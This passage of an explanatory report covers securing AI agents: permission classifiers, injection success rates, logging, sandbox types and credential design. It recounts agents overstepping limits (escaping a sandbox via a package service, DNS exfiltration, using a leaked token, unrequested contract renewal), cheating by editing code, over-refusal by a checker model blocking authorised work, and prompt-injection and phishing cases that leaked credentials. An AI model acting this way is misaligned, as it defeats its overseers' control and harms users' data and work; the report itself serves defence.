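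Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

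An independent test in November 2026 produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. While the agents worked, the checkers approved many actions that went beyond the task: 54% in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions.

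The tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one, a user asked for the deletion of old experiment files without stating whose files, and the benchmark's answer allowed only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checkers therefore had to guess the rules as well as apply them. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

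| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error. With the scope stated, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that agents overstep less when the prompt states their limits. However, each added sentence was derived from the benchmark's answers, so it contained every rule that mattered. A team writing its own sentence may leave one out.

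Claude Code's rates are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the checker's decisions on them were inconsistent. It approved 13 of the 24 on one occasion, 10 on another and 16 on a third.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's checker got slightly worse and Qwen Code's did not improve. Claude Code's checker went from ten misses to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but the model refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another part of the test, the number of authorised actions the checker blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

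Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, yet approved 16 of them, mostly because the harm seemed limited or reversible. Ordinary code could prevent this error by blocking any action the checker rates as poorly authorised.

The results also suggest a drawback to Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a test that Yang and colleagues ran with nine models, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when given the rules but not the tool results, and 4% when given both. Anthropic had found that its classifier performed worse on overeager actions when it also received tool results and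 the agent's messages. Yang and colleagues put no malicious text in the checkers' input, so their test doesn't measure the danger that Anthropic was trying to avoid.

The harness could avoid much of this conflict by looking up the relevant facts itself and giving them to the classifier, which then wouldn't need to read everything the agent has read. Auto mode already does this in some cases. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness gives the classifier the repository's current status.

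### Repeated attempts

At an 83% catch rate, 17 of every 100 bad actions pass. If an agent attempted ten bad actions and the guard's misses were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or about 84%. This is an illustration and not a measured result. Real misses are probably related, because a guard that misreads a request once is likely to misread it again.

Assuming that attack attempts are independent can overstate how often repeated attacks on a model succeed. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The real rates were lower, perhaps because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

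Later models resist injection better. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from failures. These figures don't show how much a separate guard would help, because they measure a defended model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a different Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8 after 15 attempts.

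Testers have to run the same attacks with and without a guard to isolate its effect. VentureBeat reported such a comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The type of task mattered more than the safeguards, since none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment even without them.

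Trajectory Labs made a similar comparison for Anthropic in 2026, with 72 prompt injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

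The attacks in that test were developed against Opus 4.7, not against the guards. Adaptive attacks can be much more effective. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that with one purpose-built injection classifier in place, no fixed attacks succeeded, but 28% of adaptive ones did.

### The case for guards

Despite these errors, guards can make distinctions that fixed rules can't. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode compared the role with the request and stopped the action. A fixed rule could ban that role, but it would also block users who needed it. In another case, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

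A guard that reads a proposed comment or patch might also detect that it is misleading, which Sapien's fixed rules couldn't do.

A guard may also do better than a tired or hurried person. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Auto mode may have done much better here than in Yang and colleagues' test because these commands were more obviously dangerous than the ambiguous actions in that test.

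Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. It has also created "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A model still has to recognise these actions, so a hard deny is a less certain protection than withholding the secret. A team that follows Czarniak's two-layer scheme would enforce such limits in code where it can and use the guard for the rest.

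### What to log, and where

Because guards miss some attacks, teams also need records of what the agent did. Czarniak wants teams to log an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs centrally. GitHub keeps the prompts, proposed changes, patches and the firewall's record of network requests from each run. It masks known secrets in these files before storing them, because a working password in a log would be a new leak.

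A log can contain only what passes the point where the team records it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compare what controls in different places can observe:

| Where the control sits | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway in front of the tool servers | The full content of requests that pass through it | Programs the agent runs directly, and often tool servers on the same machine |
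| The harness | The tool's name, the values passed to it and the session | What a background program does after the tool call ends |
| The operating system's kernel | Files opened, programs started and network destinations | The content, and which tool call or session was responsible |

Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, captures the widest range of activity but the least context, and it records programs unrelated to the agent. Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 actions through each arrangement, covering four of the 15 paths. With the harness's permission checks and a gateway combined, eight of the 15 actions still took effect without a check. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, checked seven and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls. It could in principle have observed more, but it wasn't monitoring those events.

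Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at the harness and kernel levels. Suppose a security agent starts a test that leaves a program running in the background. The harness log contains the command that started the test, and a kernel log might show that the program later opened a credentials file and contacted a website. An investigator needs both logs to connect the theft to the agent.

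Isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, and customers' security teams found that their usual monitoring software couldn't observe activity inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Records of an attack can also expose other agents to it. After an internal exercise, Anthropic employees shared a working malicious prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The employees added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

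### Toxic flows and authorised calls

Czarniak recommends toxic flow analysis, which monitors the paths data takes while an agent runs, with the aim of keeping sensitive internal information from reaching unvetted outside destinations. For example, if an agent reads a private configuration file and then prepares a public comment, the monitor should check whether the comment contains anything from the file.

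Conventional security tools use taint tracking, which labels data from a particular source, follows the label through each step of the program, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a place where it shouldn't be. A language model has no equivalent steps to follow, because anything in its context can influence any word it writes. If a tracker labelled everything an agent writes after reading something sensitive, it would flag every comment and pull request from an agent that scans private code, because that agent reads sensitive material from the start. Searching only for exact copies of sensitive text would cause fewer false alarms, but it would miss a summary of an unpatched vulnerability.

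Czarniak calls taint tracking for language models a complex architectural challenge, though SEAgent avoids part of it by labelling agents, tools and databases. Checking tools before deployment helps establish that nobody has altered them, but it can't show what an agent will do with them later, so Czarniak also considers active monitoring necessary.

Even a complete log may show no sign of an attack. Anthropic notes that if malicious text causes an agent to send data through a service it is allowed to use, the log will show only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore inspects tool results before they reach the agent, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

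Inspecting tool results doesn't help when the instruction comes from the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee pasted in routine-looking instructions that included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier had nothing anomalous to catch, because the user had asked for the work. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defences were network controls that block the transfer whoever requests it and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

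## Isolating the agent and the code it runs

Network controls and file restrictions limit what a program can reach, so they hold no matter who gives the agent its instructions. Teams apply them by running the agent in an isolated environment with its own restricted view of files, programs and the network. A vulnerability harness also has to isolate the program the agent is testing.

### The agent and its target

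The agent reads untrusted code and usually has a shell. Text hidden in the code might hijack the agent, or the agent might overstep its task on its own. The agent also needs a connection to its model, which the target program does not. To test suspected flaws in the program, the agent attacks it with exploits that may take full control of it. If the agent and the program share an environment, a successful exploit may also reach the agent's files and its connection to the model.

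Anthropic recommends running an agent that only reads code in a container, and running the target and its proofs of concept in a microVM or a full virtual machine with no route to production systems. Its example code, the *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), instead runs both agents and targets in containers protected by gVisor, and won't start outside them unless the user overrides this restriction. The harness's interactive commands that only read and write files can run without a sandbox if a person approves each tool use.

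*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries of an isolated environment. The boundary with the host machine protects the machine's files and programs, while the boundary with the network protects the data inside the environment and other people's systems. An environment that nobody can break out of may still leak all the data in it if it can contact any website.

Many developers run coding agents without isolation. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use these agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and university forums, so the figure is only a rough indication.

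### Five kinds of isolation

The five main options differ mostly in how they treat the kernel. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, start other programs or use the network. If isolated code makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may let the code take over the whole machine.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What an escape would require | Time to start |
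|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | 6–30 ms |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a configuration mistake | 300 ms |
| gVisor | The kernel, but only through gVisor's own replacement | Flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel, or a configuration mistake | 200 ms |
| MicroVM | The hardware, through a small layer of software | A flaw in that layer | 100 ms |
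| Full virtual machine | The hardware, through a larger layer of software | A flaw in that layer, which has more code to attack | Seconds |

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the first four times as approximate figures, but it describes tests only of its own process sandbox and of Docker, a widely used container system. The last figure is from a hosting company's guide, *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*

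**Process sandboxes** are the quickest to start and the simplest to set up. The kernel enforces rules on what a program may read, write or contact, so the team doesn't have to build a separate system image. The built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI work this way. According to gVisor's documentation, a program in such a sandbox is "only one system call away from host compromise". Wang and Zheng's sandbox isn't meant to defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend microVMs when users who don't trust each other run hostile code on the same machine.

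Startup time matters most when every command gets a new environment. If an agent ran 40 short commands a minute, starting a container for each would add 12 seconds of waiting per minute, while Wang and Zheng's sandbox would add about a quarter of a second. A scanning harness that keeps one environment for a whole run starts it only once, so its developers have less reason to accept the sandbox's weaker boundary.

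**Containers** give each program its own view of the files, running processes and network. Their strength depends heavily on configuration. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested whether leading models could escape containers with common configuration mistakes. Large models usually succeeded on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. Teams can harden a container by making its files read-only, removing administrator rights and cutting off the network, but the container still relies on the host's kernel.

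**gVisor**, an open-source project that began at Google, is a replacement kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of its own calls to the host's Linux kernel. To escape, an attacker would normally have to exploit both gVisor and the Linux kernel, which share no code. A serious configuration mistake removes this protection. For example, if a team gives a container access to the host's container controls, code inside can use them to escape, and gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* doesn't count that as a gVisor flaw.

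Estimates of how much gVisor slows an agent vary widely with the work. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports almost no slowdown for pure computation, but says work that opens and closes many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports only 20–40% extra time for reading files in sequence and 2–5 milliseconds for each new connection. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for model responses, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds each. A security agent also waits for its model, but it compiles software too, which can involve opening thousands of files.

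gVisor also doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so some programs won't run in it. It is unsuitable for testing flaws in the Linux kernel, because an exploit inside the container would meet gVisor's kernel instead.

**MicroVMs** each run their own Linux kernel on virtual hardware. The best-known system for creating them is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run its customers' code. Firecracker omits most of the devices that a full virtual machine imitates, which leaves less code for an attacker to target. According to AWS, the devices it keeps include one for the network, one for storage and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. *Firecracker* (2020) reports that each microVM adds about 3 MB of memory overhead, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a conventional virtual machine program. It also reports slow disk access, which could have improved since.

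**Full virtual machines** are slower to start and use more memory, but they can run Windows and other operating systems that Firecracker doesn't support. Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the software that manages them and imitates their devices.

None of these options isolates code completely. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that gVisor containers started from the same image may share the underlying files in the host's memory. One container may then be able to infer something about another's activity from how long file access takes. This matters more to a company that runs many customers' code on one machine than to a team scanning its own code.

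The choice also depends on the runner. Many pipeline runners are already virtual machines, and running a microVM inside one requires hardware features that the provider may not make available. gVisor's default mode doesn't need those features, so it may be easier to use there.

### Preparing a scan environment

Anthropic recommends giving a scan environment network access only during setup. The procedure has six steps:

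1. With the network on, download everything the program needs, at the versions that production uses.
2. Build the program, install the agent's tools and start the program.
3. Run the program's existing tests to check that it works.
4. Save a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole environment at that moment.
5. Remove the network access, leaving only a connection to the model provider through a local proxy.
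6. Load the snapshot at the start of every run.

Reloading the snapshot discards anything the previous run left behind, including any files a hijacked agent planted, but it doesn't help if the snapshot itself is compromised. Outside libraries can run install scripts during setup, while the network is on, and a malicious library would be saved in the snapshot and present in every later run. Teams should therefore keep credentials out of the environment during setup as well.

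Removing network access also keeps the software from changing during the scan. The team whose agent had tested an outdated library now builds containers with every library fixed at its production version, so that the search agent and the verifier both test what an attacker would face. Scanning with a newer library than production could do more harm, because the agent could miss a real flaw and no odd finding would prompt an engineer to investigate.

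The rest of the environment has to resemble production too. The agent may miss flaws that depend on a missing database or message queue, and it may report attacks that a missing firewall or login gateway would have blocked. When one penetration testing team let its agent send requests to the running application and query its traffic logs, nearly all of the agent's findings were real. Where copying production is impractical, Anthropic suggests starting with agents that only read the code and allowing more time for verification.

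Leaving another connection open, to a service that supplies software packages, can give an agent a route to the internet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had such a connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the package service had internet access so that it could download packages, and the agents made it send requests for them. According to GitLab (2026), which sells pipeline software, OpenAI and Hugging Face say the agents compromised the service within roughly the first half hour of the test.

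After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all work in that research environment, initially blocked all outbound connections and removed the package service, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. MicroVMs alone would not have stopped the agents from getting online, because the agents went through a service they were allowed to contact. A scan doesn't need the package service when every package is already in the snapshot.

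Name lookups are an easily overlooked way out of a sandbox. Before a program contacts a website, it normally requests the site's numeric address from a name server, and that request can carry hidden data. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot this way, because the network filter didn't cover lookups. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) closes this route by giving the microVM no network card. All traffic goes through a program on the host machine, which looks up the names and blocks internal addresses even if the allowlist includes them. If the agent tries to reach a site that isn't on the allowlist, a person has two minutes to approve it.

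### Anthropic's three containment patterns

Anthropic has used a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Isolation | Who decides on exceptions | What a hijacked agent could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A gVisor container that lasts for one session | Nobody | The temporary files in that container |
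| Claude Code | The developer's machine | A process sandbox | The developer | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | The user's computer | A full virtual machine | The administrator sets limits in advance | The folder the user has shared |

The damage listed assumes that the isolation works and that nobody has connected the agent to other services.

Claude Code originally asked the developer before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to these prompts. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files, write inside the project folder and run most commands without asking, with the network off by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure the effect on attacks. Developers may look harder at the prompts that remain, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they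 do.

A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's restrictions, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can cause a command to run without them.

Claude Cowork is meant for office workers, many of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic's first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception, but Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the machine and kept the code the agent runs inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts that code. The agent can now help the user when the machine breaks.

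Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Without that isolation, administrators have to decide which servers to trust, as they would with any other software.

### Three gaps in the containment

The phishing exercise in the previous section, in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, got around Claude Code's defences without breaking any isolation. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so a team that wants to keep credentials out of the agent's reach may have to exclude the folder that holds them.

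An outside researcher showed that Claude Cowork could leak data to a destination Anthropic had approved. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so the service was on its allowlist. A malicious file in the user's folder contained both hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy that enforced the allowlist let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

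Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use everything the site offers. It added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The new proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish these requests from any other customer's.

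A security team could face the same problem with GitHub. An agent allowed to fetch code from GitHub may also be able to post that code to a stranger's repository there, as in Guan's test of Copilot, where credentials leaked through a commit. Giving the agent read-only access to a single repository would protect better against such leaks than approving the whole site.

The third gap was the loss of live monitoring. Endpoint security software, which watches the programs on a company's computers, could detect that Cowork's virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. A pipeline team that moves its agents into virtual machines should expect the same loss, and may need to install monitoring inside the machine or record the traffic leaving it.

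### Failures in custom software

Anthropic concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". gVisor, the virtual machine software and the kernel's system call filters all held up, but the files got out through the proxy that Anthropic had written to enforce its allowlist. Established isolation software has faced skilled attackers for many years, unlike a company's own additions.

The proxy checked destinations as designed, so the mistake was partly in the rule it enforced. A more mature proxy with the same allowlist would also have let the files through. The fix required more custom code, which will also need testing.

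Two other flaws support Anthropic's point more directly. Both were in the network filter of Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic has fixed them. The first, described in GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, allowed all outside connections when a policy listed no allowed sites, a setting that should have blocked them all. The second let a program disguise a forbidden destination as an approved one.

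According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the first flaw lasted from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until 26 November. The second lasted from the same release until the spring of 2026. Guan, who reported the second flaw on 3 April, complained that Anthropic gave it no CVE and didn't mention it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had found the flaw itself and released a fix on 31 March. The first flaw did receive a CVE, but for an underlying library that many Claude Code users wouldn't recognise. A team that relies on such a sandbox should update it promptly and test that it blocks a forbidden connection, since the team may never see an advisory.

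Established software can also fail. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was another company's commercial product. It was built to distribute packages, but OpenAI was relying on it to help contain agents trained to find vulnerabilities.

### What isolation cannot stop

Isolation doesn't improve an agent's judgement. A perfectly isolated agent can still be misled by a hidden comment that describes vulnerable code as safe, or cheat by editing the source code, as Cloudflare's agents did.

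The results also have to leave the environment to be useful, but a report can contain a hidden instruction, and a patch can contain a new flaw. Ghosh's system returns an agent's changes as a patch, checks each file against a policy before applying the patch, and requires explicit consent for sensitive files. These checks can keep an agent from quietly changing the pipeline's configuration, but they don't show whether a fix is correct.

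Permitted connections carry a similar risk. Ghosh states that the system controls which destinations the agent can contact, but not what it sends them. An approved site that fetches pages on request could pass data on to an unapproved one. The connection to the model must stay open, so the provider will receive whatever source code the agent puts in its context.

The more connections a team allows, the less isolation protects it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol's attack skills in a simulated network and gave it open internet access, so the environment did not block its connections to outside services. OpenAI reports that the model looked for a way into the simulation by using a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public and by registering accounts with outside companies. The institute says a possible cause is that nobody had told the model how it could use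 the internet.

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI advises companies not to assume any single control is fully reliable, and to use several that fail independently. In that case, isolation failed, but a monitoring alert on 19 July about unusual use of internal accounts led OpenAI to discover the attack about 11 days after the agents had regained access to the internet.

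## Identities, credentials and third-party tools

An agent in a secure sandbox can still do whatever its credentials allow on the systems it can reach. If it has a developer's GitHub login, someone who hijacks the agent can change the company's code without escaping the sandbox. The possible damage depends heavily on whose identity the agent uses, how much access comes with it and how long that access lasts.

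### Borrowed accounts

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use a person's account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials.

If a security agent uses a maintainer's account, the logs will attribute its actions to the maintainer, even if hidden text in a pull request tricked it into copying private code to a stranger's repository. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hijacked agent exports a customer list at 2 a.m. and the security logs show an employee making a legitimate export. An agent using a maintainer's account also gets all of the maintainer's access, including to projects unrelated to its task. If they share one credential, the team can't revoke the agent's access without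 also locking out the maintainer.

A pipeline's general token has much the same faults. Any program in the job may be able to use it, so reviewers can't reliably tell from the logs whether the agent or a test script did. NIST points out that API keys and ordinary tokens don't prove who is using them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, Markdown files and logs.

Czarniak recommends giving each agent its own machine identity, an account for software, and tying it to a human controller. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also recommends keeping agents' identities separate from employees'. It describes an agent's identity as its software components, runtime and current task, and often the client and session. With those details, a log entry could record which runner the patching agent used to open a pull request and which maintainer had asked for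 the fix.

Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, would leave the human out of some of these identities. *Zero risk isn't the job* describes two arrangements in which accountability is clear. In one, a service account, such as an autonomous code reviewer's, does one job for the business with no human identity attached. In the other, an employee runs an agent with their own credentials and answers for what it does. Accountability becomes ambiguous in between, when an agent carries a person's identity into systems that the person isn't watching. Leaving the human identity out of a service account is compatible with Czarniak's advice if the human controller is only the agent's registered owner, who answers for the agent but whose access the agent can't use.

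### Standing tokens and short-lived ones

Czarniak advises teams to issue tokens only when an agent needs them, make them short-lived and bind them to the repository and branch under review. For example, suppose a company has 40 private repositories and asks an agent to fix a flaw in one of them. If someone hijacked the agent, the two kinds of token would expose:

| | Developer's standing token, with access to all 40 repositories | One-hour token for one repository and branch |
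|---|---|---|
| Private code the agent could leak | All 40 repositories | One repository |
| Code it could change | Every branch without extra protection | One working branch |
| Route into a release | Changing the main version directly, where no rule prevents it | Proposing a bad change that someone then merges |
| Use after the run | Until the token expires or someone revokes it | One hour at most |
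| Name in the logs | The developer | The agent |

The narrow token doesn't protect the repository the agent is working on. It can also have wider effects than its permissions suggest. If a push to the branch starts a pipeline job with other credentials, the agent could get those credentials by changing a script that the job runs. Cline's sorting agent couldn't push code, but it shared a cache with a job that could publish software.

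Where the code host can't tie a token to a single branch, the team can protect the other branches with repository rules. OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the system they protect. In its example, a coding agent is allowed to inspect a private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request to fix a bug. The agent then finds instructions in the repository to install an unapproved library and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent lacks permission to merge. The agent can still waste time or propose a harmful fix.

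Giving tokens a short lifetime mainly helps when someone finds one later, in an old log or a saved file. It helps less against a hijacked agent, which can do a lot of damage in an hour. NIST also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a protocol that makes a token work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching key. A stolen token is then useless without the key, but an attacker who controls the agent may be able to use both from inside the job.

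Teams can avoid storing some long-lived keys by using workload identity federation. The pipeline service signs a statement identifying the running job, and the cloud provider checks the signature and issues a short-lived credential for that job. Czarniak and OpenAI both recommend this. It leaves no permanent cloud key on the runner, but the job still receives a working credential, and the agent may receive it too.

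### Keeping secrets away from the agent

A stronger design never gives the agent the credential. The agent's requests go through a proxy, which works roughly like this:

1. The agent sends a request, such as one to open a draft pull request, without the real credential.
2. The proxy identifies the session and checks whether it may make that request.
3. If so, the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request to GitHub.
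4. The proxy returns GitHub's reply to the agent.

Clinton argues that an agent's environment "should never hold a credential worth stealing". When Claude Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy adds the credentials for outside services, so they never enter the agent's sandbox. Anthropic says that when Cowork runs on a user's computer, the credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, and an administrator can revoke it without affecting the user's access.

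This design would have prevented the theft of credentials in many of the pipeline attacks described earlier, in which hijacked agents wrote them into issues and commits. An agent can't reveal a secret it has never had, even if its user tells it to. An attacker could still steal a session token if the agent holds one, but the token would give access only to what the session could already reach.

The proxy doesn't stop the agent from misusing its access. If the proxy lets an agent comment on issues, a hijacked agent can publish the details of an unpatched flaw through a properly authenticated request to GitHub. The proxy's rules therefore need to specify which actions and repositories are allowed, as well as which websites. Clinton suggests removing dangerous actions one by one, for instance by letting an agent read and search but never delete, but adds that this works less well for agents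 with a browser or a command line, because they may find another way to perform a removed action.

A proxy also can't protect secrets it doesn't manage. Developers sometimes leave passwords in source code, and a security agent is likely to come across them. NIST warns that even tightly limited agents may use forgotten credentials to gain more access.

An agent can also gain access through other agents. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic respond to production incidents. It could read logs, use Slack and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it to a newer model without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, it found the cause before any human arrived, so it messaged another agent that could write code and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

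Anthropic approved of the result and now uses agents this way regularly. But a list of the first agent's credentials wouldn't have shown that it could get another agent to write code, and a hijacked agent could request a harmful change in the same way. Human review limited the damage such a request could do, so teams should treat the access of every agent that accepts requests from theirs as part of their own agent's access.

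### Delegation and revocation

When an agent acts for a person or another agent, the receiving system needs to know who authorized the agent and for what. OpenAI proposes creating a token for each task that records who asked for the work, which runtime is doing it, and what the task allows. The harness then exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action. In the bug-fixing example, the harness could get one credential to read the repository and another to open a draft pull request. If the agent tried to publish the software because of instructions in hidden text, the exchange would not issue a publishing credential.

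That refusal depends on how well someone has described the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. OpenAI wants actions like this to require a new grant of permission or a stronger approval.

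Much of the necessary technology already exists. OAuth, a protocol for connecting online services without sharing passwords, has had a standard for exchanging tokens since 2020. Darinor explains that the exchanged token can name both the person who delegated the work and the agent doing it, so the log no longer records everything as the person's work. But Darinor adds that nobody yet enforces the chain of delegation. If one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, a service may have no reliable way to check that each handoff was authorized.

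NIST lists several standards that could help:

| Question | Standard | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling? | SPIFFE, which gives programs verifiable identities | Available |
| What may it access? | OAuth 2.0 | Available |
| Which exact actions may it take? | Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth | Available |
| How can programs identify themselves across several systems? | WIMSE | Emerging |
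| How can authority shrink each time an agent passes on work? | Transaction Tokens | In development |

Teams also need to be able to withdraw an agent's authority. OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A central credential service can refuse to issue new tokens, but old ones may work until they expire because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether it has been revoked. A one-hour token can therefore keep working for at most an hour after it is revoked.

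OpenAI therefore advises responders to pass the revocation on to every affected system and then verify that it worked. Cline's staff deleted the wrong publishing token and did not check that the revocation had worked. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that agents require a response within minutes. Cowork administrators can disconnect every user's outside services at once, including in active sessions, or block only one group or one service's write actions.

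### What the standards bodies haven't settled

It is still unclear what an agent's identity should be. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), still describes the work as a potential project whose scope depends on feedback. NIST has advice that teams can use now, but no finished design for them to copy.

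The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also working on the problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocols. An IETF working group had adopted the proposal by September, but only as a starting point for the group's own draft.

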